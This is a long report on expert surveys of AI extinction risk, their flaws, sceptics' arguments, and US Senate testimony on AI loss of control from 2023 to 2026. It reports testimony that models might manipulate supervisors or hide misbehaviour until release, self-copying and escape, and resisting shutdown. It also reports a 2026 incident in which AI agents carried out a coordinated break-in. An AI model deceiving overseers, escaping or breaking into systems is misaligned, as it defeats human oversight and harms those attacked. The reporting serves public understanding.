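AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies (about 10%), then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. For the version of the question that specified no cause or time limit, the median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives matching figures.

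The median doubled, probably without a big change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answers. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The answers also predate the Hugging Face incident by 19 months.

### Four true headlines from one set of answers

AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to the three versions of the question in the 2024 round. The mean was 18.2% and the median 10%. Some 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A newspaper could report this in at least four ways without printing anything false:

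1. *Half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 10% risk of human extinction or disempowerment.*
2. *AI researchers put risk of human extinction or disempowerment at almost one in five, on average.*
3. *Typical AI researcher gives humanity a 90% chance of avoiding extinction or disempowerment.*
4. *Three in four AI researchers put risk of extinction or disempowerment below 25%.*

The "one in five" headline would probably make the field seem close to panic, while the "90% chance" headline would make it seem fairly calm. The average is higher than the typical answer because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. Suppose the lower half of respondents averaged 3% and the quarter who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 12% (both averages are invented for illustration). The remaining quarter must then have averaged about 55% for the overall mean to reach 18.2%. On those assumptions,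 hardly anyone would hold the average view, because a large group would think disaster unlikely and a smaller group would think it about as likely as not.

Small changes of wording can make a true headline false. Replacing "at least 10%" with "more than 10%" would almost certainly make the claim about half of researchers wrong, because so many people answer exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues wrote "greater than 10 percent" in one passage about the 2023 results, though their summary has "at least a 10% chance". IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quoted that passage and also called the 5% median a mean, when the mean was about three times as high.

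Shortening the outcome to "extinction" would also be wrong. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she doesn't know how much of the probability respondents put on everyone dying and how much on permanent disempowerment. Based on their written comments, she thinks the share for literal extinction may be low.

### Other experts and other questions

A team at University College London got very different results by asking an open-ended question. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports.

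The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending or crippling humanity and still worry more about other problems. Still, 3% is low. If half of all researchers firmly believed the chance was at least 10%, more of them would surely mention it without a prompt. Some of them probably answered 10% because the survey asked for a number. AI Impacts' respondents rank their worries much as the London team's do. In the 2024 round, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

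*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues the dangers of AI. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers in between. The organisers asked the 272 participants to pick the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030, and no risk was picked by more than 27% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). "Dangerous capabilities", the category nearest to loss of control, was just behind at 21.6%.

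The Delphi panel put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm in the next five years at 10% unless there were more safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* Geoffrey Hinton gives the same figure for AI killing everyone within a decade, and Hubinger gave it as a minimum. It was also the median in AI Impacts' latest round, for extinction or disempowerment at any time in the future. These matching figures don't show that the experts agree, because they are estimates for quite different events. The Delphi panel's threshold for catastrophic harm was over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a very destructive hurricane can cause losses that large. Hinton told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

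Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on the question. In February 2026, 59 people who planned to attend a summit on existential security, most of them leaders and thinkers in AI safety, agreed to share their estimates. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question and got even higher estimates.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
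|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| 59 people at an AI safety summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | Late 2025 or early 2026 | As AI Impacts, with "unimpeded" added to the question | 40–60% | 50.5% |

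*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that a likely reason for the gap is that the Harvard audience chose to spend an evening on the subject. The same applies to the summit, where many of the 59 respondents work on existential risk because they think it is high. Their median is therefore not independent evidence that the risk is high. But they have thought about the question far more than a computer-vision researcher surveyed by AI Impacts.

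Individual insiders' estimates vary more widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, in one of Palisade Research's video interviews. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented among the interviewees.

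People who advise governments on security were more worried about misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the recent loss-of-control incidents all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. They disagreed about nearly everything, but more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up.

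A more recent poll of AI researchers is too small to settle much. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's break-in and the September resignations. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, a third found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% favoured slowing development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently writing about the same poll, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Both figures could be right if Playtech's leaves out those who want a complete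 stop.

### Objections to the surveys

Most of the published criticism is about AI Impacts, because its numbers are the ones campaigners quote. Grace answers the criticism at length in her FAQ, but her answers vary in quality.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. The magazine also linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Critics of the movement say this focus on AI distracts from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

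Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. She also says that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. Her reply is a good defence against the claim that she recruited worried people. It does less to answer the complaint about the question itself, since the London survey suggests that few researchers raise extinction unless someone asks.

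People are bad at expressing very small probabilities, so a respondent who writes 5% might mean one in a million. There is some evidence for this. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels, gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. Grace points out that someone who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that other researchers have not yet repeated the result. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her reply is fair as far as the median is concerned, but if a few examples can change the answers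 that much, the answers are hardly fixed beliefs.

Only 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggested that about 10% is normal for a mailing this large, and notes that the London survey's response rate was 4%. Critics have also suspected that unconcerned people gave up halfway, but 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the last page, which rules this out. Grace calculates that in the worst case, with the least worried 5% dropping out and another 5% skipping the question, the median would still have been 5%.

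The people who never opened the survey are a bigger problem, which Grace addresses with an indirect test. She looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken part to sound the alarm. Their median was also 5%, which is strong evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the result. But if the number is supposed to reflect expertise, it is odd that people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else.

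**Unrepresentative samples.** Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so correcting for that would raise the numbers a little. Portfolio reports that the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, who now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may also attract people who are optimistic about their field's potential. It isn't clear whether these biases together raise or lower the estimate of danger, since people who expect rapid progress may either welcome it or fear it.

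Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but many of the same people also forecast what AI would be able to do, and those forecasts have moved a lot. In 2022, AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2060. Its 2023 respondents put that date at 2047. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

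Answers about timing also change with the wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by certain years, and asked the other half in which year that chance would reach certain levels. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. Researchers who were asked about occupations gave a date nearly 70 years later than those asked about tasks, although doing every job seems to be much the same as doing every task.

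The disagreement has lasted into 2026. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2042. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), assuming this happens this century. These dates are later than 2042, even though the milestone leaves out physical work and the forecasters had seen more than a year of additional progress. The comparison with top professionals sets a higher bar, but that hardly explains the difference.

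Sometimes a figure published as a probability measures something else. In 2025 the institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress, and it corrected the report after critics pointed this out.

Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She says the surveys are still useful because many people assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers show that this is false. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology relies on a guess, even if nobody writes it down. Both points are right, but they don't justify quoting the 5% or the 18% as a measurement.

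### The sceptics' case

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that people who forecast doom don't describe it in enough detail for anyone to test. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," Khlaaf told Scripps News. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* also quotes Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, on the idea that an AI could design a virus to wipe people out. Xing compared making a pathogen to building with Legos without instructions, since the order, temperature and environment all have to be right. He said that if it were easy, designing drugs would be too.

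Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that many people already ask AI systems which lab experiments to run, so a more capable system could trick one of those people into making the virus. Nate Soares suggested that a self-improving system might use an automated lab and not need a human. Both men assume an AI much smarter than any that exists, which is the point in dispute.

Killing everyone is also much harder than wrecking a society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and some depend little on electricity or trade, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions would still need another way to reach the survivors. This is a strong reason to think extinction is less likely than collapse, but it doesn't show that people could keep control of advanced AI. Someone could agree with Xing about viruses and still think that a swarm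 of agents might take over a large part of the internet, as Amodei fears.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the idea that capable machines would want to take over. He has argued for years that the drive to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence itself. He also thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, however large they get, because they learn too little about the physical world from text. He expects engineers to build limits into better designs as they go, much as they made aircraft safe by improving them over decades.

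LeCun's opponents argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a system might resist people as a means to an end, even without a lust for power. This argument, which researchers call instrumental convergence, assumes only that the system pursues goals competently. LeCun's low opinion of language models has looked weaker since a group of them kept up a coordinated break-in for more than a week. His comparison with aircraft depends on early AI failures staying small enough to learn from, and the history of aviation can't settle whether they will.

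Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out the more moderate sceptical position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this automation leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and its performance on open-ended ones. They also think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. So they want to reform institutions and strengthen society's ability to withstand shocks, which they consider the most neglected defence.

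The Hugging Face incident partly supports this view, because the damage was limited and OpenAI could still shut the operation down. But OpenAI's agents broke into an organisation without any organisation adopting them first, so slow adoption protects people less when the AI acts on its own.

Sceptics about extinction are often quite worried about other AI risks. In a WIRED panel summarised in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Khlaaf warned that using AI models to run nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. Kapoor said that attackers might have a temporary advantage over defenders in cybersecurity for the next few years.

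### What do they actually disagree about?

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for LeCun's view, since he knows the arguments well and rejects them. The correlation could arise because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because worried people are more likely to learn them.

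Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. As with Hinton's and Tegmark's figures, two estimates of p(doom) often rest on different outcomes, time spans and assumptions about regulation. Williams's 70% and a sceptic's 5% might come from people who would mostly agree if they were asked the same question. Experts also use the same technical terms for different things. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers said that artificial general intelligence already existed, and 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. About 26% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, while OpenAI says that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement does not. When two experts argue about whether self-improving AI is dangerous, one may be thinking of today's coding agents and the other of a system that replaces the whole research staff.

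But experts also disagree about facts, and shared definitions would not settle those disagreements. They differ on whether automating AI research would bring a sudden jump in ability, as Christiano expects, or run into bottlenecks such as the open-ended tasks that Kapoor and colleagues describe. They differ, too, on whether training tends to produce systems that gather power and hide it, and on whether tests can reveal this before release. Evidence on these questions should accumulate as companies automate more of their research, although Selsam's objection to trusting test results would still apply. Experts disagree as well about how well ordinary defences, such as security teams and backup systems, would hold up against a large group of agents.

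Experts who agree about the risk can still disagree about what to do. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 34% said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower progress. The share who chose much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. There was far more agreement on safety research, with 72% saying it should get more or much more effort.

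## What was the US Congress told before July 2026?

Between May 2023 and June 2026, members of Congress heard from people on nearly every side of the experts' disagreement, though seldom at the same session. How much they heard about loss of control depended a good deal on who presided. In 2023 and 2024, the best-known AI hearings took place in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as the senior minority member. Both wanted to regulate the companies, and they called the series "Oversight of A.I." After Republicans won the Senate majority, attention moved to the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz of Texas, where members and witnesses talked mostly about winning the AI race.

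| When | Session | Who led it | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee, "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | Blumenthal (Democrat) | Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, Gary Marcus of New York University |
| 25 July 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee, "Principles for Regulation" | Blumenthal | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei |
| 17 September 2024 | Judiciary subcommittee, "Insiders' Perspectives" | Blumenthal | Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell, David Evan Harris |
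| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee, "Winning the AI Race" | Cruz (Republican) | Altman and executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft |
| 3 March 2026 | Commerce subcommittee, "Less Hype, More Help" | Ted Budd (Republican) | Three people from industry, one from a think tank |
| April 2026 | House Oversight subcommittee roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" | Eric Burlison (Republican) | Executives, academics and policy advocates |
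| Late April 2026 | Panel in the Capitol | Bernie Sanders (independent) | Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan |
| 11 June 2026 | Senate Banking Committee, "AI and the American Dream" | Tim Scott (Republican) | Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and three others |

### May 2023: a licence for powerful AI

Altman testified under oath on 16 May 2023 and asked the senators to regulate his industry. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the session in Tech Policy Press.

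John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and then asked each of them for two or three rules in plain English. Altman wanted:

1. an agency that licenses any AI project above a certain level of capability and can take the licence away;
2. safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
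3. audits by independent experts.

Altman came closest to describing loss of control with the test for self-copying. He did not explain why a model that copies itself would be dangerous, and Kennedy did not ask. Kennedy asked instead whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency, and Altman replied, "I love my current job." Kennedy also asked whether he made a lot of money.

Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted the licence to apply as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and not to the models of the day. He suggested setting the threshold either by the amount of computing power that goes into a model, which would be easier, or by what the model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, which would be more accurate. Smaller companies and open-source projects would have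 lighter rules.

Montgomery disagreed. She thought government should regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections or hiring, mostly through existing agencies. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, who had compared powerful AI to a nuclear plant that nobody may build without a licence, told her he could not understand that position. Her approach would have left a gap on loss of control, since a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it has not yet been put to a use that the rules would cover.

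Blumenthal read out an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs". Blumenthal had said in his opening remarks that his own biggest nightmare was mass unemployment, and he asked what Altman's was.

Altman did not correct Blumenthal and talked about employment. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it did tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Marcus, a psychologist known for criticizing the field, then said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal gave Altman another chance to answer. Altman said he feared his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways,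 and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still did not mention extinction or machines that people cannot stop. Later that month he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction.

Senator Blumenthal had just quoted a warning about the end of humanity, but Altman gave him an answer about the labour market. Nothing Altman told him was false, but the conversation moved beyond jobs only when Marcus, a rival witness, interrupted. Marcus added that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting beside him.

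Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about songwriters whose work trains AI models, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota about fake information on polling places, and Alex Padilla of California about languages other than English. Near the end, Hawley listed several dangers: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked "Did I miss anything?" and went straight on to the pause letter. Marcus had signed it but supported its spirit more than its exact terms. Altman thought safety standards mattered more than a fixed waiting period, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Cory Booker of New Jersey said "Nobody's pausing" and thought the question was therefore academic.

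Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Altman thought it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but he also wanted a conversation about more capable systems. Senator Hawley's office put election integrity and company liability in the headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

### July 2023: "rogue" AI

Ten weeks later Blumenthal opened the next hearing with loss of control. According to Hendrix (2023), in another *Transcript*, he told the witnesses that people in Connecticut kept using the word "scary", and that what gripped them was the image of a machine "out of control, autonomous self-replicating". He thought those fears deserved an answer, and he spoke of a device that resists anyone who tries to turn it off. (The recording is the better authority for exact words. In the transcript "extinction"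 comes out as "extension" and Anthropic as "philanthropic".)

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists only three witnesses, all of whom had already signed public warnings about AI. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how opinion was divided across the field, but their testimony gave senators more than one explanation of how people might lose control of AI.

Bengio said he had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but after ChatGPT he thought it might be a few years or a few decades away. He said severe harm could come from malicious people, or from a system that develops strategies at odds with what people want. He gave governments four things to work on: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems act as intended, how capable they are, and how much they can affect the world. The last three correspond closely to the conditions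 for loss of control in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs.

Bengio told Blumenthal that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of a hundred". He did not give the starting probability or explain the calculation, so nobody could check the figure. Because some people would ignore any law, he also wanted research on defences against rogue AI. He wanted it done in several secure non-profit laboratories across allied countries, so that if one country stopped being a democracy, it would not be the only one with the technology.

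Russell asked, "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" *AI Regulation* (2023), a page from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs, opens with a version of that question. He reminded the senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and joked that humanity had treated the warning like an email from approaching aliens and sent an out-of-office reply. His technical explanation was the King Midas problem, in which a system pursues exactly the goal it was given, but the goal is wrong. He said that social media algorithms that maximise clicks had learned to manipulate people, and that language models were worse in one respect because nobody knows what their goals are.

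Russell proposed a kill switch that people would have to use if an AI system broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. But such a rule depends on somebody noticing in time. He also wanted regulators to recall any system that broke the rules until its maker could prove it would not break them again. He argued that this would pull money into safety research, because a company that did not understand its own product could go out of business. By his figures, about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation.

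Amodei divided the risks by time. Bias and misinformation were already here, misuse of AI for science and engineering came next, and in the long term models might "threaten humanity as they become truly autonomous". He spent most of his spoken statement on misuse. Anthropic had studied whether AI could help people make biological weapons and found that existing tools could supply some of the missing steps, but unreliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that AI would supply all of them within two to three years. A senator could easily have concluded that misuse was Anthropic's main fear. When asked later about autonomous models, he guessed that they were further off, but perhaps not by "a whole, whole lot".

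The senators mostly asked about subjects other than loss of control. Blumenthal began by asking about the 2024 election. Hawley asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, then chips from Taiwan, and then Kenyan workers who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent material for ChatGPT. Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and phone scams, and Blackburn returned to the subject of musicians.

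In the second round of questions, Blumenthal returned to the subject of control. He described superhuman AI that might decide on its own to create a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply, and asked whether defences were within reach. Amodei replied that regulators first needed a way to measure the danger, or their approval would be "a rubber stamp". Blumenthal also asked about "safety brakes" for systems that spread like a virus. Amodei supported them, saying that testing was a young science and a dangerous model would eventually pass the tests.

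Accounts of the hearing emphasized different things. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, put his warning about controlling AI under the headline but listed election security as the first topic. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), led with Big Tech, supply chains and offshored jobs. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, began as a plan to note a handful of quotes, which its writer dropped because there were so many. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Future is Here* (2023), counted the hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year and told clients about the "bipartisan unanimity" on regulation.

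That unanimity was about regulating AI in general and did not extend to any one danger. The subcommittee met again on 12 September 2023 with witnesses from Nvidia, Microsoft and Boston University's law school (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). The next day the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, which were closed to the press.

### September 2024: former insiders

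For the hearing "Insiders' Perspectives", Blumenthal and Hawley invited people who had left the big companies. Hawley explained that executives had given the subcommittee rosy predictions and "always seem to have a very significant financial interest". The new witnesses had less to gain, though people who leave a company in protest aren't a random sample of its staff.

According to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, told senators that the biggest gap between insiders and the public concerned AGI. She said the public took it for science fiction or marketing, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treated it as a serious goal. Many people at these companies thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it might take only one to three. Many of the same people thought that success would be very disruptive at the least, and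 "at a maximum could lead to literal human extinction". Toner was reporting what other people believed, as Jacob Coxon would two years later. She herself did not know how long there was to prepare or how hard control would be.

She then described the companies' case against early regulation in her own terms. By her account, they had no good science for telling when their systems would be smarter than people, or for preventing massive harm, but they promised to be careful while profit and competition drove their decisions. She asked for modest measures that would be useful however fast AI progressed, such as transparency rules, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

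William Saunders gave the clearest technical account of loss of control in the three Judiciary hearings. He had spent three years at OpenAI working on ways to help people understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. He said that companies train models by having people reward them when they *appear* to do the right thing, and that a sufficiently capable model could learn to manipulate its supervisors or hide its misbehaviour until after release. OpenAI had set up a team to find better methods, but it no longer existed. Saunders also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

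At the very end, Blumenthal asked when AI would be as smart as people, and Saunders put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" at 10% or more over roughly three years. He was estimating the chance that a dangerous system would exist by about September 2027, not the chance that it would go on to do harm, so his figure is not a p(doom). Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", by contrast, was for the death of everyone.

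Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at Hugging Face who had previously worked at Google, saw no clear meaning in "human-level intelligence" and thought that building AGI might be a mistake in itself. She thought developers should make models for particular tasks, which people could test properly and control more easily. David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference at Facebook, had been to Russell's conferences and could not decide what he thought about the danger AI posed to humanity. But he told Blumenthal that the researchers there wanted almost the same policies as he did: liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI-made content.

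If that is right, a legislator does not need to settle the dispute over extinction before acting, though some measures address only one kind of harm. Labels on deepfakes do not stop an agent from hiding its behaviour from its developer, and a teenager in a faked photograph gets no help from the controls Saunders wanted before a dangerous model is released.

Hawley read Toner a passage from the May 2023 record in which Altman described OpenAI's extensive testing and independent audits, and asked if it was accurate. Toner replied that one could fairly describe the company's activities that way, but that what mattered was how much was enough and who decided. As an example, she said that in the early days of GPT-4, Microsoft had launched the model to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board that the two companies shared. Asked whether OpenAI was doing enough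 to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research moved, and that she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right.

Hawley also asked her about the claim that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. She called it an "all-purpose excuse" and said China was regulating its AI industry quite heavily. Blackburn asked whether systems that act differ from systems that only think. Toner replied that every leading company was working on agents, and that these were still fairly basic.

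Most of the other questions were about election deepfakes, privacy, journalism and sexual images of children, which were all current problems. Blumenthal cited a survey in which one in ten preteens and teens reported that friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children.

### May 2025: Altman changes his advice

In his first major hearing of President Trump's second term, Altman testified before the Commerce Committee with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the computing provider CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four companies would profit from building more AI infrastructure, and no witness was there to criticise them. Cruz framed the decision as a choice between America's history of "entrepreneurial freedom" and "the command and control policies of Europe".

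In 2023 Altman proposed an agency that could take away a company's licence. He later told senators that requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". When Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

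Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Altman whether he would be content with no rules at all. Altman replied that he thought some policy was good, but that as he learned more about how the world works he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He gave no other reason for changing his position.

In 2023 he had already warned that clumsy regulation could let China get ahead, and he had wanted to spare small companies. But he had argued for licensing then because models would one day be powerful enough to need it. By 2025 they were considerably more powerful, so by his own reasoning the case for a licence should have been stronger.

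The change in the senators' questions probably explains the shift in Altman's testimony at least as much as any change in his views. Blumenthal and Hawley had asked how to restrain the companies, while Cruz's committee asked how to help them build. Both times, Altman mostly gave senators something close to what they seemed to want. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, he agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development.

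Loss of control barely came up. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that the witnesses' testimony helped him sleep at night because he had been worried about "Terminator and Skynet coming after us". He then asked each of them what the country needed to win the race. The other worries were about jobs, deepfakes, children who befriend chatbots, and developers who build on Chinese models such as DeepSeek.

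### March to June 2026: who sets the subject

Senator Budd of North Carolina held a hearing on 3 March 2026 titled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". "Safety" referred to patients and factory workers. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) is a summary of the hearing, not a transcript. Demetri Giannikopoulos, of a company that makes AI for radiologists, testified that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year. Brittany Ng of Siemens said industrial AI had halved the time machines stood idle. Damion Shelton of Agility Robotics warned about Chinese humanoid robots that send data to remote servers.

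The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, came closest to dissenting, complaining that the government had spent too little on AI research. Budd asked all four witnesses whether better access to government data would help them.

The Legis1 summary of the hearing includes no exchange about loss of control. The summary is short and may have left one out, but much discussion of the subject would be surprising, because the hearing's title had already classed such worries as hype and none of the four witnesses worked on them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, did urge formal safety standards in written comments it submitted the day before the hearing.

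Many executives attended the House Oversight roundtable in April, titled "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened by praising a panellist's automated factories as "the closest thing to Star Trek" he had seen. But AP reported that the discussion soon turned to existential concerns. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

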